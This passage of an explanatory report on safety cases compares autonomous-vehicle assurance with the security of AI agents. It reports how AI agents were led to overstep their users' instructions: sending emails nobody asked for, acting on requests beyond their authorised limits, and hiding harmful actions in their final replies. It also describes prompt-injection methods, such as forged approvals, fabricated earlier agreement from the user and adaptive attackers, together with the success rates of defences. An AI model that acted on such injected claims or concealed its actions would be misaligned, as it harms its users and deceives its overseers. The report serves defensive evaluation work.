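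Cruise, a rival then owned by General Motors, had a worse failure in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her and stopped. The software misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is unsafe if someone is under the car, but developers might well treat it as the safe option when something unexpected happens, because it is a sensible response to most minor collisions. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles so that they would stay still after such a crash. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA had omitted the dragging.

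A second recall that Waymo filed in November 2026 also concerned what a car does after it first responds correctly. A car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, then had a collision after something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A test that ends when the car obeys the officer would not detect this failure.

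Foreseeable events can be just as hard to judge. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school. The child had minor injuries, according to NHTSA, which also noted that it was drop-off time and that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Every scenario catalogue includes a child running out from behind a parked car. Comparing the car with a reference driver who has a fixed reaction time can test whether it braked soon enough after the child appeared, but not whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly outside a school at that hour.

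### Turning a claim into an alarm

These cases show why a safety case needs in-service measurements other than crashes, such as UL 4600's safety performance indicators. An indicator is useful only if the company has agreed in advance on a threshold and on what it will do when that threshold is crossed.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a safety case claims that a car wrongly passes at most one stopped school bus in 10,000, and the fleet meets 500 such buses a day. That allows an average of 0.7 violations a fortnight. The company could decide to keep its cars away from schools if the number reaches a threshold:

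| Violations in a fortnight that trigger action | False alarms, if the claim is just true | Detection, if an update makes the rate ten times worse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% of fortnights | 99% |
| 4 | 0.6% of fortnights | 92% |

Choosing a threshold in advance is valuable because people can easily explain away a third violation after it happens. The right number depends on how harmful a violation might be and how much is lost by restricting the service. For driving into deep water, a threshold of one is reasonable.

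Waymo's recall reports describe a working system of this general kind. Its staff review events from the road, a field safety committee can restrict operations or order urgent software changes, and a safety board decides on recalls. But the reports give no thresholds, so an outsider can't tell whether Waymo was following a rule when it restricted driving on the day of the flood, or when it began installing the school-bus fix 44 days after the first known case. When deciding on the school-bus recall, the board considered how often human drivers commit the same offence. The comparison is relevant to the risk, but it could also make a clear violation look tolerable.

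Indicators also depend on who collects the data. In January's school-bus case, the remote assistant had told the car that the signals were off. An indicator that relied on that answer would have recorded a lawful manoeuvre, but the bus's cameras recorded the violation. To find what its own data misses, a company therefore needs some measurements that don't come from its cars, such as reports from schools, road crews and the police.

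### Familiar hazards, unfamiliar details

School buses, roadworks, floods, police officers and children all appear in ordinary driving manuals. This evidence suggests that the main problem was overly broad categories, rather than whole categories missing from the analysts' lists. A car could pass tests with cones and still drive between the cones on a particular night. However, these cases may make the lists look more complete than they are, because regulators hear about failures that break a recognisable rule, and investigators tend to file a strange event under the nearest familiar heading.

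Waymo's low crash rate is good evidence that average harm is low on the streets it has driven, which can be shown without a complete list of hazards, but it is weak evidence that the hazard analysis is complete. By the rule of three, a hazard that has not yet caused a serious crash could still cause one as often as every 90 million miles. At the rate Waymo was driving in early 2026, that would be about two serious crashes a year from each such hazard, and there could be several such hazards.

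Waymo makes a similar distinction. It says it uses its safety case to decide before each release whether the cars are safe enough, and uses crash data to check that decision afterwards, not to make it. The check should cover the safety case's specific claims as well as average safety. If a safety case claimed only that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, the incidents with school buses and roadworks would not have contradicted it. California banned the cars from freeways because a narrower claim, that they stay out of closed lanes, had repeatedly proved false.

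## What changes when an adversary writes the inputs?

The road crews who confused Waymo's cars with their cones did so by accident. If someone had moved the cones to lure a car into a closed lane, a different standard would apply. ISO 21448 covers misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee, but it excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. Borg and colleagues likewise left security out of SMIRK's safety case.

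Separating accidents from attacks lets carmakers use different methods for each. This separation doesn't suit an agent that handles email, because messages containing honest mistakes and messages meant to deceive arrive in the same inbox and can look alike. An assurance case for such an agent has to cover both.

### Effort in place of frequency

Carmakers deal with attacks under ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). It defines a cybersecurity case, the counterpart of a safety case, as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risks are not unreasonable. Engineers rate each risk by its impact and its attack feasibility, meaning how easily someone could carry out the attack. They use feasibility instead of frequency because attackers, as itemis' *Attack Feasibility* explains, choose the path that takes the least effort rather than acting at random.

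The standard has four levels of feasibility, from very low to high. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, point out that it leaves analysts to decide exactly what the levels mean. One approach is to add up points for the effort an attack requires. The ranges below come from EVITA, a research project on vehicle security, and the two sets of ratings are invented:

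| Factor | Possible points | Reprogramming a brake controller | Emailing an agent a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0–19 | 10 (up to six months) | 0 (a day) |
| Expertise | 0–8 | 6 (expert) | 3 (proficient) |
| Knowledge of the system | 0–11 | 7 (internal documents) | 0 (public) |
| Access | 0–10 | 4 (up to a month) | 0 (unlimited) |
| Equipment | 0–9 | 4 (specialised) | 0 (standard) |
| Total | 0–57 | 31 | 3 |

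EVITA has five difficulty bands. A total of 25 points or more puts an attack in the hardest band, and 9 or less puts it in the easiest. If the email's author also needed the company's internal instructions to the agent, that would add 7 points, but the attack would still only reach the second-easiest band.

Analysts also combine these ratings differently from the probabilities in a fault tree. In the factory press example, an injury required both a control fault and a failed light curtain, and multiplying their small probabilities gave a tiny one. An attacker who needs both failures will try to cause both, so EVITA rates a combination of steps by its hardest step. When several paths lead to the same harm, the easiest one sets the rating. In Abouelnaga and Jakobs's example of false speed limits, one attack scores 2 for feasibility and another scores 5, the easiest, so blocking only the first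 would leave the threat at 5.

Ratings also go out of date. According to itemis, attack feasibility almost always rises over time, as new tools and published attacks reduce the effort required. ISO/SAE therefore includes monitoring and incident response in the engineers' duties, and suggests layers of defence so that the second can contain an attack that gets through the first.

*Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) describes a proposed target for attack feasibility ratings. This target, called targeted attack feasibility, is the rating an attack should have once engineers have added their defences, and it would be the nearest equivalent of an acceptance criterion. It is set out in ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles* (2026), which was still a draft in July. The draft also sets out assurance levels, which determine how rigorously engineers work on each security goal. The levels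 depend on how much harm an attack could do and how remotely someone could launch it. *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2026) also proposes using them to decide how independent the assessor must be.

### A stopped car, put there on purpose

In the earlier example of a stopped car, Salay and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame on the probability of a crash. Much of the reassurance came from how rarely the car meets the dangerous situation. Suppose an attacker parks the stopped car, and chooses a crowded street because that is the worse of the two conditions in the analysis:

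| | Ordinary driving | Staged by an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the situation arises | 0.0022 per frame | 1 |
| Share of approaches in crowded scenes | At most 4.3% | 100% |
| Upper bound on a harmful sequence of misses | 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on a crash | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame | 2.06 × 10⁻³ per approach |

The detector is the same, but the bound is about 9,400 times higher. The first bound is per random tenth of a second of driving, and the second is per staged approach. An attacker cares about the second because they can stage the scene instead of waiting for it to occur. Staging accounts for a factor of about 450, and choosing a crowded street accounts for the remaining factor of 21.

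The staged figure is an illustration and probably far too high for this attack, because the researchers tested so few crowded scenes. With the measured miss rate, the chance of a crash would be about one in 10 million per staged approach. But both figures assume that misses are independent and that the attacker uses only listed conditions. If the attacker found a vehicle the detector never detects, nearly every approach at full speed could end in a crash.

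### A thousand attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. An attacker can send 1,000 emails for almost nothing and spread them across many people who use the same agent, whereas staging 1,000 scenes on a public road would be expensive and conspicuous.

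A clean test result is much less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. If 1,000 test attacks all fail, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the success rate is below 0.3%. At a rate just below that, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that this chance is at most 5%, testers would need about 58,000 attacks, all of them failures, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack they had tried.

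Real attempts to break into a system are rarely independent of one another, and this often helps the attacker. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of someone guessing passwords without repeating a wrong guess. With 1,000 possible passwords, the first guess has a 0.1% chance of being right. After 900 failures, the next has a 1% chance, and the attacker is certain to succeed by the thousandth. The attacker could also sell the list of wrong guesses.

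A success can also make later attacks easy. An average success rate of 0.1% might mean that each email works once in every 1,000 attempts, or that one email in 1,000 works every time. In the second case, resending a failed email is pointless, but an attacker who finds one that works can keep using it until somebody notices.

### Which evidence still counts?

The argument from road testing assumes a stable operating profile. Littlewood and colleagues argue that security never has one, because attackers abandon ideas that fail, learn about the system and invent new ideas. An attack that nobody had imagined can become common. They acknowledge that the contrast with accidents may be overstated, since from the owner's point of view nature also produces inputs that nobody thought of. But an attack may well become more frequent because it succeeded, whereas low sun doesn't become more frequent because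 it caused a crash.

Coverage of a finite list of factors is also weaker evidence when an adversary writes the inputs. Tests that cover every pair of values can still leave most combinations of three untested. Engineers can tolerate such gaps if the dangerous combinations are rare, but an attacker can look for those combinations and produce them on demand. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every possible attack in advance, even in principle.

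Redundancy also gives less protection against an adversary, because a camera and a lidar that seldom fail together by accident may do so when someone targets both. A long record of safe operation may also be weak evidence of security, since even a vulnerable system can run indefinitely without a breach if nobody attacks it. The record is evidence of resistance to attack only if people have tried to break in, and it is stronger evidence the harder they tried.

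Evidence about the limits on what a system can do, whatever its input, holds up best against an adversary. According to Salay and colleagues, the detector must miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames to cause a crash, whether glare or an attacker is responsible. Similarly, an agent that can't send messages can't email anyone's invoices to a stranger, which is one reason designers try to isolate untrusted text from powerful tools. The limit itself must also withstand attack, because a safeguard that prevents accidents may not stop someone who is trying to get past it.

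Monitoring can still reveal an attack that nobody predicted, although attackers will try to avoid it and the first victim may be harmed before the attack is detected. Crash statistics are still good evidence about accidents, but an assurance case needs separate evidence for its claim about attacks.

### Security measured in hours of attack

Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring security by the effort an attacker must spend, much as engineers measure reliability by the time until a failure. Effort includes time, money, skill, and practice on another copy of the system. A bribe also counts as effort, even though it might take no time.

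Let E be the effort needed for the next breach. The probability that the system withstands an effort of x is

R(x) = P(E > x)

In the simplest model, every hour of effort is equally likely to produce a breach, and the system's chance of withstanding x hours of attack is R(x) = exp(−λx), where λ is the expected number of breaches per hour. Suppose a breach takes 40 hours on average (an invented figure). The system then has a 78% chance of withstanding a ten-hour attack. If 100 people each attack it for ten hours and their efforts simply add up, that chance falls to about one in 70 billion. But if all 100 try the same ideas in the same order, it is still 78%. The true figure depends on how much their ideas overlap and whether they share what they learn.

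The constant rate is doubtful even for a single attacker. Attackers probably try their best ideas first, which would lower the rate over time, but they also learn as they go, which would raise it. Littlewood and colleagues thought these effects might roughly cancel out but had no data to test this. They also left open whether unlimited effort would always succeed.

The American government's Orange Book security ratings depended on the safeguards in a system's design. A system with a higher rating might well be more secure, but nobody could infer from its rating how it would perform under attack. The car industry's proposed assurance levels have the same limitation, because they are based on the rigour of the engineering.

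To get better evidence, Littlewood and colleagues suggested having "tame" attackers attack a system, recording what they did and interviewing them. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) reported a pilot experiment. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (1995) then described two experiments that investigated the problems of measuring attackers' effort and rewards.

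Security claims still seem better based on attackers' effort than on time, because effort identifies which attackers the claims cover. But a measurement made with human attackers may go out of date when software can do their work.

### An honest email and a forged one

Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. An agent responsible for refunds should pay if that is true, but not otherwise. An email making a false claim need not contain hidden commands or suspicious wording.

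*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) uses this example to argue that no fixed policy can prevent every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests. It draws on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which people may share it. The paper applies the same test to an agent's actions. An attacker can lie about any of these things, for example by inventing an approval. An attacker can also accept the rules but argue that breaking them would serve the user, perhaps because an important client is about to leave.

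The proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent, one where the approval is genuine and one where an attacker has forged it. The agent must therefore pay with the same probability, p, in both. It wrongly pays the forger with probability p and wrongly refuses the honest employee with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. An agent that pays only 10% of the time stops 90% of forgeries but also refuses 90% of genuine requests.

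The mathematics does not settle how much harm either error does. If only one such email in 10,000 were forged, a company might reasonably pay them all and accept the occasional loss. That could be sensible if the errors were accidental, but forgers decide how many emails to send, and a company that always paid would presumably receive more forgeries.

### From 0.67% to 96.7%

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested how agents and defences handle such emails. They generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that the user's assistant already had authority to act, and the other contained a neutral request. In some tests, the user asked only for a summary, so the agent should not have sent anything. In others, the user asked it to reply. The table gives the share of cases in which it sent an email:

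| User's request | Clause in the email | Llama-3.3-70B | SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Summary only | Claim of authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Reply | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Reply | Claim of authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

Although SecAlign is a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection, it sent far more unwanted emails. The false claim added only three or four percentage points. The main problem was that both models often replied when the user hadn't asked them to, a functional insufficiency that occurs even without an attacker.

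SecAlign's training may also have made the model worse at flagging more conventional attacks. Neither model sent an email when tested on 4,300 of these attacks, which people had written for a public challenge. But when the researchers asked the models to report anything suspicious, Llama flagged 89.8% of the attacks and SecAlign only 54.6%.

Two detectors from Meta could barely distinguish the paired emails, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 where guessing would score 0.5. This is unsurprising because the detectors read only the email, and whether its claim is false depends on what the user has authorised.

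Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better at first. In a sample of 150 scenarios, the original emails made it send a reply in only one (0.67%). The researchers then had the same model write new attacks and revise them after each failure, with advice from another model acting as a judge. The attacker had three series of up to 15 emails for each scenario, and it succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios. Its most common tactic was to fabricate an earlier message in which the user agreed.

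Repetition alone can't explain the difference, because 45 independent attempts with a 0.67% chance each would succeed at least once in only 26% of scenarios. The attacker's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases, so much of the improvement came from its initial strategy, which the researchers had given it detailed advice on. Revision accounted for much of the rest. A developer who had measured only the original 0.67% would have greatly underestimated the risk.

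The researchers also sent the most successful emails, unchanged, to other models. These emails worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases, on GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. Newer models may resist these particular emails, but the result is a reason not to assume that models used to check one another fail independently.

In another test, the attacker was supposed to use only persuasion, without inventing quotations or agreements. This rarely worked on Claude but succeeded in 79% of cases on GPT-5.2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat that figure as a rough indication because the attacker sometimes broke the rules.

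Two further experiments needed no deception. In the first, with 300 scenarios, a user let an agent carry out certain requests from another person, who then asked for something outside those limits. Previous acceptable requests helped the agent recognise the limits:

| Model | Carried out the improper request, with no history | After earlier acceptable requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
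| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

An attacker who could influence that history might use it to teach the agent the wrong limits.

In the second, with 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked for an authorised internal task and an unauthorised message to someone outside the company. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the other two fell to zero. This simple rule greatly reduced unauthorised messages, but it also made legitimate outside messages wait for approval.

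### Can the agent check?

The impossibility proof applies only if the honest and forged situations still look the same after the agent has made every check it can. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that some deployments may have no such pair. For example, if a trusted source correctly tells the agent whether the refund was approved, the agent can distinguish the two situations and the proof does not apply.

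Such a source often exists. The agent could look for the approval in the company's expenses system. If an email quotes something the user supposedly wrote, the agent could search the user's sent messages. It could also ask the user.

The agent in the adaptive experiment had none of these options. Its only tool was for sending email, and its instructions told it not to ask the user whether to send. The 96.7% success rate is therefore strong evidence against letting an agent judge claims just by reading them, but much weaker evidence about an agent that can check them. Even without any checking, a rule against sending email when the user asks only for a summary would have defeated all the attacks. It would have blocked nothing legitimate, since every email sent in those scenarios counted as a mistake. The experiment therefore shows models failing to respect a limit that a simple rule could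 have enforced, whereas the proof concerns cases where no rule can separate right from wrong.

Those cases are more likely when the user types "handle my email", because some replies are then legitimate and the user hasn't said which. Checks help here too, but each covers only some claims. Checking the sent folder can expose a forged quotation, but it can't show whether a client has really been waiting since Monday. A digital signature can confirm which account sent an email, but the account's owner may be lying. Asking the user would resolve many doubts, but a user who must approve everything gains little from an agent and may start approving requests without reading them.

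Developers can list an agent's tools even though they can't list every lie an attacker might tell. For each tool, they can decide which uses rely on a stranger's claims and what the agent must check before acting. A change to a supplier's bank details can wait until someone confirms it by calling a number already on file, while a reply confirming lunch probably doesn't need a phone call.

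## What do attack tests on AI agents show?

Researchers test how well agents resist prompt injection by attacking them and reporting the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. The rate depends on who attacks, how many tries they get, what counts as success and which safeguards are on. In one company's tests of a single model, published in September 2026, the rate ranged from 0% to 57%.

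### 464 attackers and 13 models

The largest public tests are competitions. In one described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Average success rates were 27.1% for attacks placed in material the agent read and 5.7% for attacks typed to it directly. The paper's table gives an overall rate of 12.7%, but the raw totals give 3.4%, so the averages must use a different denominator.

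A later competition tested attacks placed in material the agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks the agent to summarize urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

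In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of this. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini in all 37.

The published rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because they count only attempts in which the agent also concealed what it did. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those. Opus 4.5 concealed the action 24% of the times it took it, so it must have taken it in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. Someone whose invoices have gone to a stranger is worse off even if the agent admits it, so an assurance case about harm should use the rate of harmful action.

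The attackers had unrealistic advantages, since they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. This claim seems too strong, because an attacker with less information but more skill or time might do better.

For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts. This could happen even if each model had only a few weaknesses, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates. Attackers could score repeatedly with small variations on an attack that worked, instead of running out of weaknesses to exploit. One template, barely changed, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

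The organisers also took a sample of attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on others. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while attacks that had worked on the much weaker Qwen3 VL never succeeded on Opus 4.5. Testing a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore make it look more secure than it is.

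### An announcement with the wrong time

Tests also depend on the attacker's goal. Many benchmarks check whether an attacker can make the model abandon the user's task and do something unrelated. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could instead alter the result while the model still does the task. For example, if a user asks for an announcement of a workshop that starts at 10 a.m., the attacker might try to get a normal-looking announcement that gives the time as 11 a.m. or includes the organiser's private phone number.

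They tested seven models, allowing three attempts per task. Every model was more vulnerable to these subtler goals than to the usual fixed ones. On language tasks such as answering questions, Meta-SecAlign-70B, the model trained to resist injection that also did badly on the paired business emails, gave these results:

| Attacker's goal | Tasks in which at least one attempt succeeded |
|---|---|
| A fixed, unrelated outcome | 3.2% |
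| A plausible answer with harmful content | 18.4% |
| A plausible answer with an error | 36.7% |

The attackers in the last two rows had no extra attempts and did not adapt to the model. A model may have learned only to reject requests that look out of place. That would protect an email agent from crude attacks, but not from someone who wants it to get one bank account number wrong.

### Twelve defences, attacked again

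Developers usually test a defence against a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence. Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero, and the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Some of the 12 were meant to stop users from getting harmful content out of a model. These five were meant to stop prompt injection:

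| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to screen the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

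With the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark, the rate had been as low as 1% for the first two and 2% for the third.

The automated attacker was a language model that generated attacks and revised them based on the defended agent's responses. The researchers checked the successes by hand, because automated attackers sometimes exploit flaws in the scoring software instead of the agent. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, in which participants beat all 40 challenges. On a subset of scenarios that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the humans in 100%.

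That comparison favours the humans, since a scenario counted as beaten if any one of them beat it. But a company whose agent reads email from the public also faces many attackers, and needs to know whether any of them will succeed.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, so the study shows that the defences can fail but provides little evidence of how much effort it takes to beat them. The researchers still consider screening useful against unsophisticated attackers. In Littlewood's terms, a defence might usefully raise the effort needed for a breach from a minute to a day, but we can't tell whether it does from attackers' 96% success rate after unlimited effort.

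### One model, many success rates

AI companies publish their own results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has unusually detailed figures. Gray Swan first tested the model with 1,804 fixed attacks from its competitions. The chance that an attacker would succeed was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. Other tests used attackers trained on the test scenarios, or attacks that people had developed against an older model:

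| Test | Attempts per scenario | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first trained attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger trained attacker | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a computer, trained attacker | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
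| Browsing, attacks from an older model | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 110 scenarios |

In the first three rows, the safeguards are probes that inspect incoming material for injected instructions. The browsing test also used software that blocks dangerous actions.

The two coding attackers had the same 40 scenarios and the same number of attempts, but Gray Swan trained the second for longer and on more varied attacks. Against another model, Claude Opus 5, the success rate rose from 2.68% with the first attacker to 90.93% with the second. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker but more vulnerable against the second. A certificate that ranked models by their results against the first attacker would therefore have put these two in the wrong order for the second.

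The number of scenarios an attacker can beat matters as much as the number of attempts that succeed. The probes cut the stronger attacker's successful attempts by more than three-quarters, but an attacker with 200 tries at each scenario could still get through in 36 of 40. Some scenarios were also easier to attack than others, which an average success rate hides. If every attempt by the first attacker had a 9.26% chance in every scenario, 200 attempts at each would almost certainly have beaten all 40, but it failed in nine.

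Anthropic describes its probes and its action-blocking software as two layers that an attacker would have to defeat independently. Multiplying their failure rates, as in the factory press example, would be unreliable because the benefit of even one layer varies widely. When both models reasoned before acting, the probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate by 80% for Opus 5 but by only 19% for Claude Sonnet 5, so the benefit measured on one model cannot be assumed for another.

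Fable 5.1 has a separate safeguard against misuse for hacking, which diverts suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, the older model handled about 64% of requests and accounted for every successful attack. The attacker succeeded in nearly nine in ten of the requests that model handled. A safeguard against one danger made the product more vulnerable to another, much as SMIRK's autoencoder stopped it braking for cones but made it ignore a construction worker. Someone who tested Fable 5.1 alone, rather than the whole system that users get, would have missed the problem.

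### Do newer models resist more?

Newer models do resist known attacks better. Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark gives the nearest thing to a fair comparison between companies. These are the chances of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over scenarios:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
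| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

The GPT figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the others from Anthropic. The comparison is only approximate because OpenAI's version had 1,810 attacks, six more than Anthropic's, and the companies used different safeguards during the tests. Anthropic also left out models that competitors had attacked directly, because the benchmark contains attacks tailored to those models, which makes them look worse.

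Earlier results also suggest that newer models resist attacks better. Anthropic had reported a record low on Gray Swan's benchmark for Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, and Fable 5.1 then improved on Fable 5. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer in February 2026 succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. By September, an attacker with 200 attempts could beat Fable 5.1 in only two of 14 computer-use scenarios, although the two tests may not have been identical.

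Developers' own tests may exaggerate the improvement. On OpenAI's internal test, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, an 18-fold reduction. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the reduction was about threefold. OpenAI uses the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train its models and to run the internal test. Such training probably helps most against attacks that resemble the ones used in it.

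Whether the gains last is much less clear. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but seven months later the stronger attacker beat the newer Opus 5 in every coding scenario. In December 2025, OpenAI found a new class of attacks on its browser agent, Atlas, and released a retrained model. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that the company warned the threat was unlikely to disappear soon.

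The models also change quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten weeks after publishing the results for Fable 5.1 (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). As with a software update to a car, someone has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

### Forecasting the worst of a million inputs

A developer might test 1,000 inputs before release and then receive a million from users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) proposes a way to use the smaller test to forecast rare behaviors at the larger scale.

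The method starts by estimating, for each test input, the probability that it would produce the unwanted behaviour. This can be far too small to observe. If the behaviour is a specific piece of text, testers can calculate its probability directly, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. They then look at how the highest probability grows as they add inputs. If p(n) is the highest among n inputs, it tends to follow a pattern like this:

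−ln p(n) ≈ C × n⁻ᵏ

Testers estimate C and k from the riskiest inputs in their sample and extrapolate. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Number of inputs | Highest probability of the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a billion | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

If testers ran each of the 1,000 inputs once, they would almost certainly see no failures. But a million inputs are forecast to include at least one that causes the behaviour about once in 60 tries.

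Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against samples with up to 1,000 times as many inputs. The forecast behaviours included giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals and choosing actions that would gain the model power. Most forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the measured value. That is imprecise for a safety case, but much more informative than knowing only that the tests found no failures.

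The method assumes that later inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. That may be roughly true of accidents, if the developer samples real requests and users don't change much, but it isn't true of an attacker who studies the system and invents a new approach. Testers could sample 1,000 attacks from one automated attacker and forecast the best of its next million, which would be a useful estimate of what that attacker could achieve with more effort. But a sample from Gray Swan's first coding attacker would contain no information about what the second had learned.

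An agent may reason at length and use several tools before it does anything harmful, so testers can't calculate its chance of causing harm from the probability of a single piece of text. They can run the agent repeatedly and count the harmful runs, but they can't measure a chance of one in a billion that way.

### What does a zero mean?

In the browsing test, none of the 1,100 attack attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 with all its safeguards on. If the attempts were independent, then by the rule of three we could be 95% confident that the success rate was below 0.27%. But there were ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and attempts in the same scenario probably tend to succeed or fail together. If each scenario counts as only one observation, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 2.7%. Even a 0.27% success rate would give little protection against an attacker who can try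 1,000 times.

Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test. The attackers had developed their attacks against an older model, and Anthropic does not report that they revised them to get past the new safeguards. In the human competition that Nasr and colleagues organised, fixed attacks had failed in every scenario, but people then succeeded in all of them. More failed fixed attacks would have tightened the statistical bound without making the defences any harder for those people to beat.

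The stronger coding attacker, which did so well against Opus 5, made 2,826 attempts that Fable 5.1 handled itself, and none succeeded. Because the attacker had beaten a similar model, this is better evidence than a zero from one that has never beaten anything. It is still limited, because Gray Swan had trained the attacker on earlier Claude models, and Fable 5.1 received only the requests that the hacking safeguard had let through, which may have been easier to resist. A fairer test would train an attacker against Fable 5.1 directly and give the model every request.

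Testers could also plant a known weakness in a copy of the agent to check their attackers, much as regulators could check reviewers of a safety case. If the attackers found it quickly but had no success against the real agent, that would be good evidence that the real agent has no weakness of that kind that can be found with the same effort.

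## Can restricting an agent make its safety checkable?

Passing an attack test is evidence only about the kinds of attack the testers tried. Engineers who can't verify a complicated component can put a simpler one around it and verify that instead.

### A planner, a checker and a fallback

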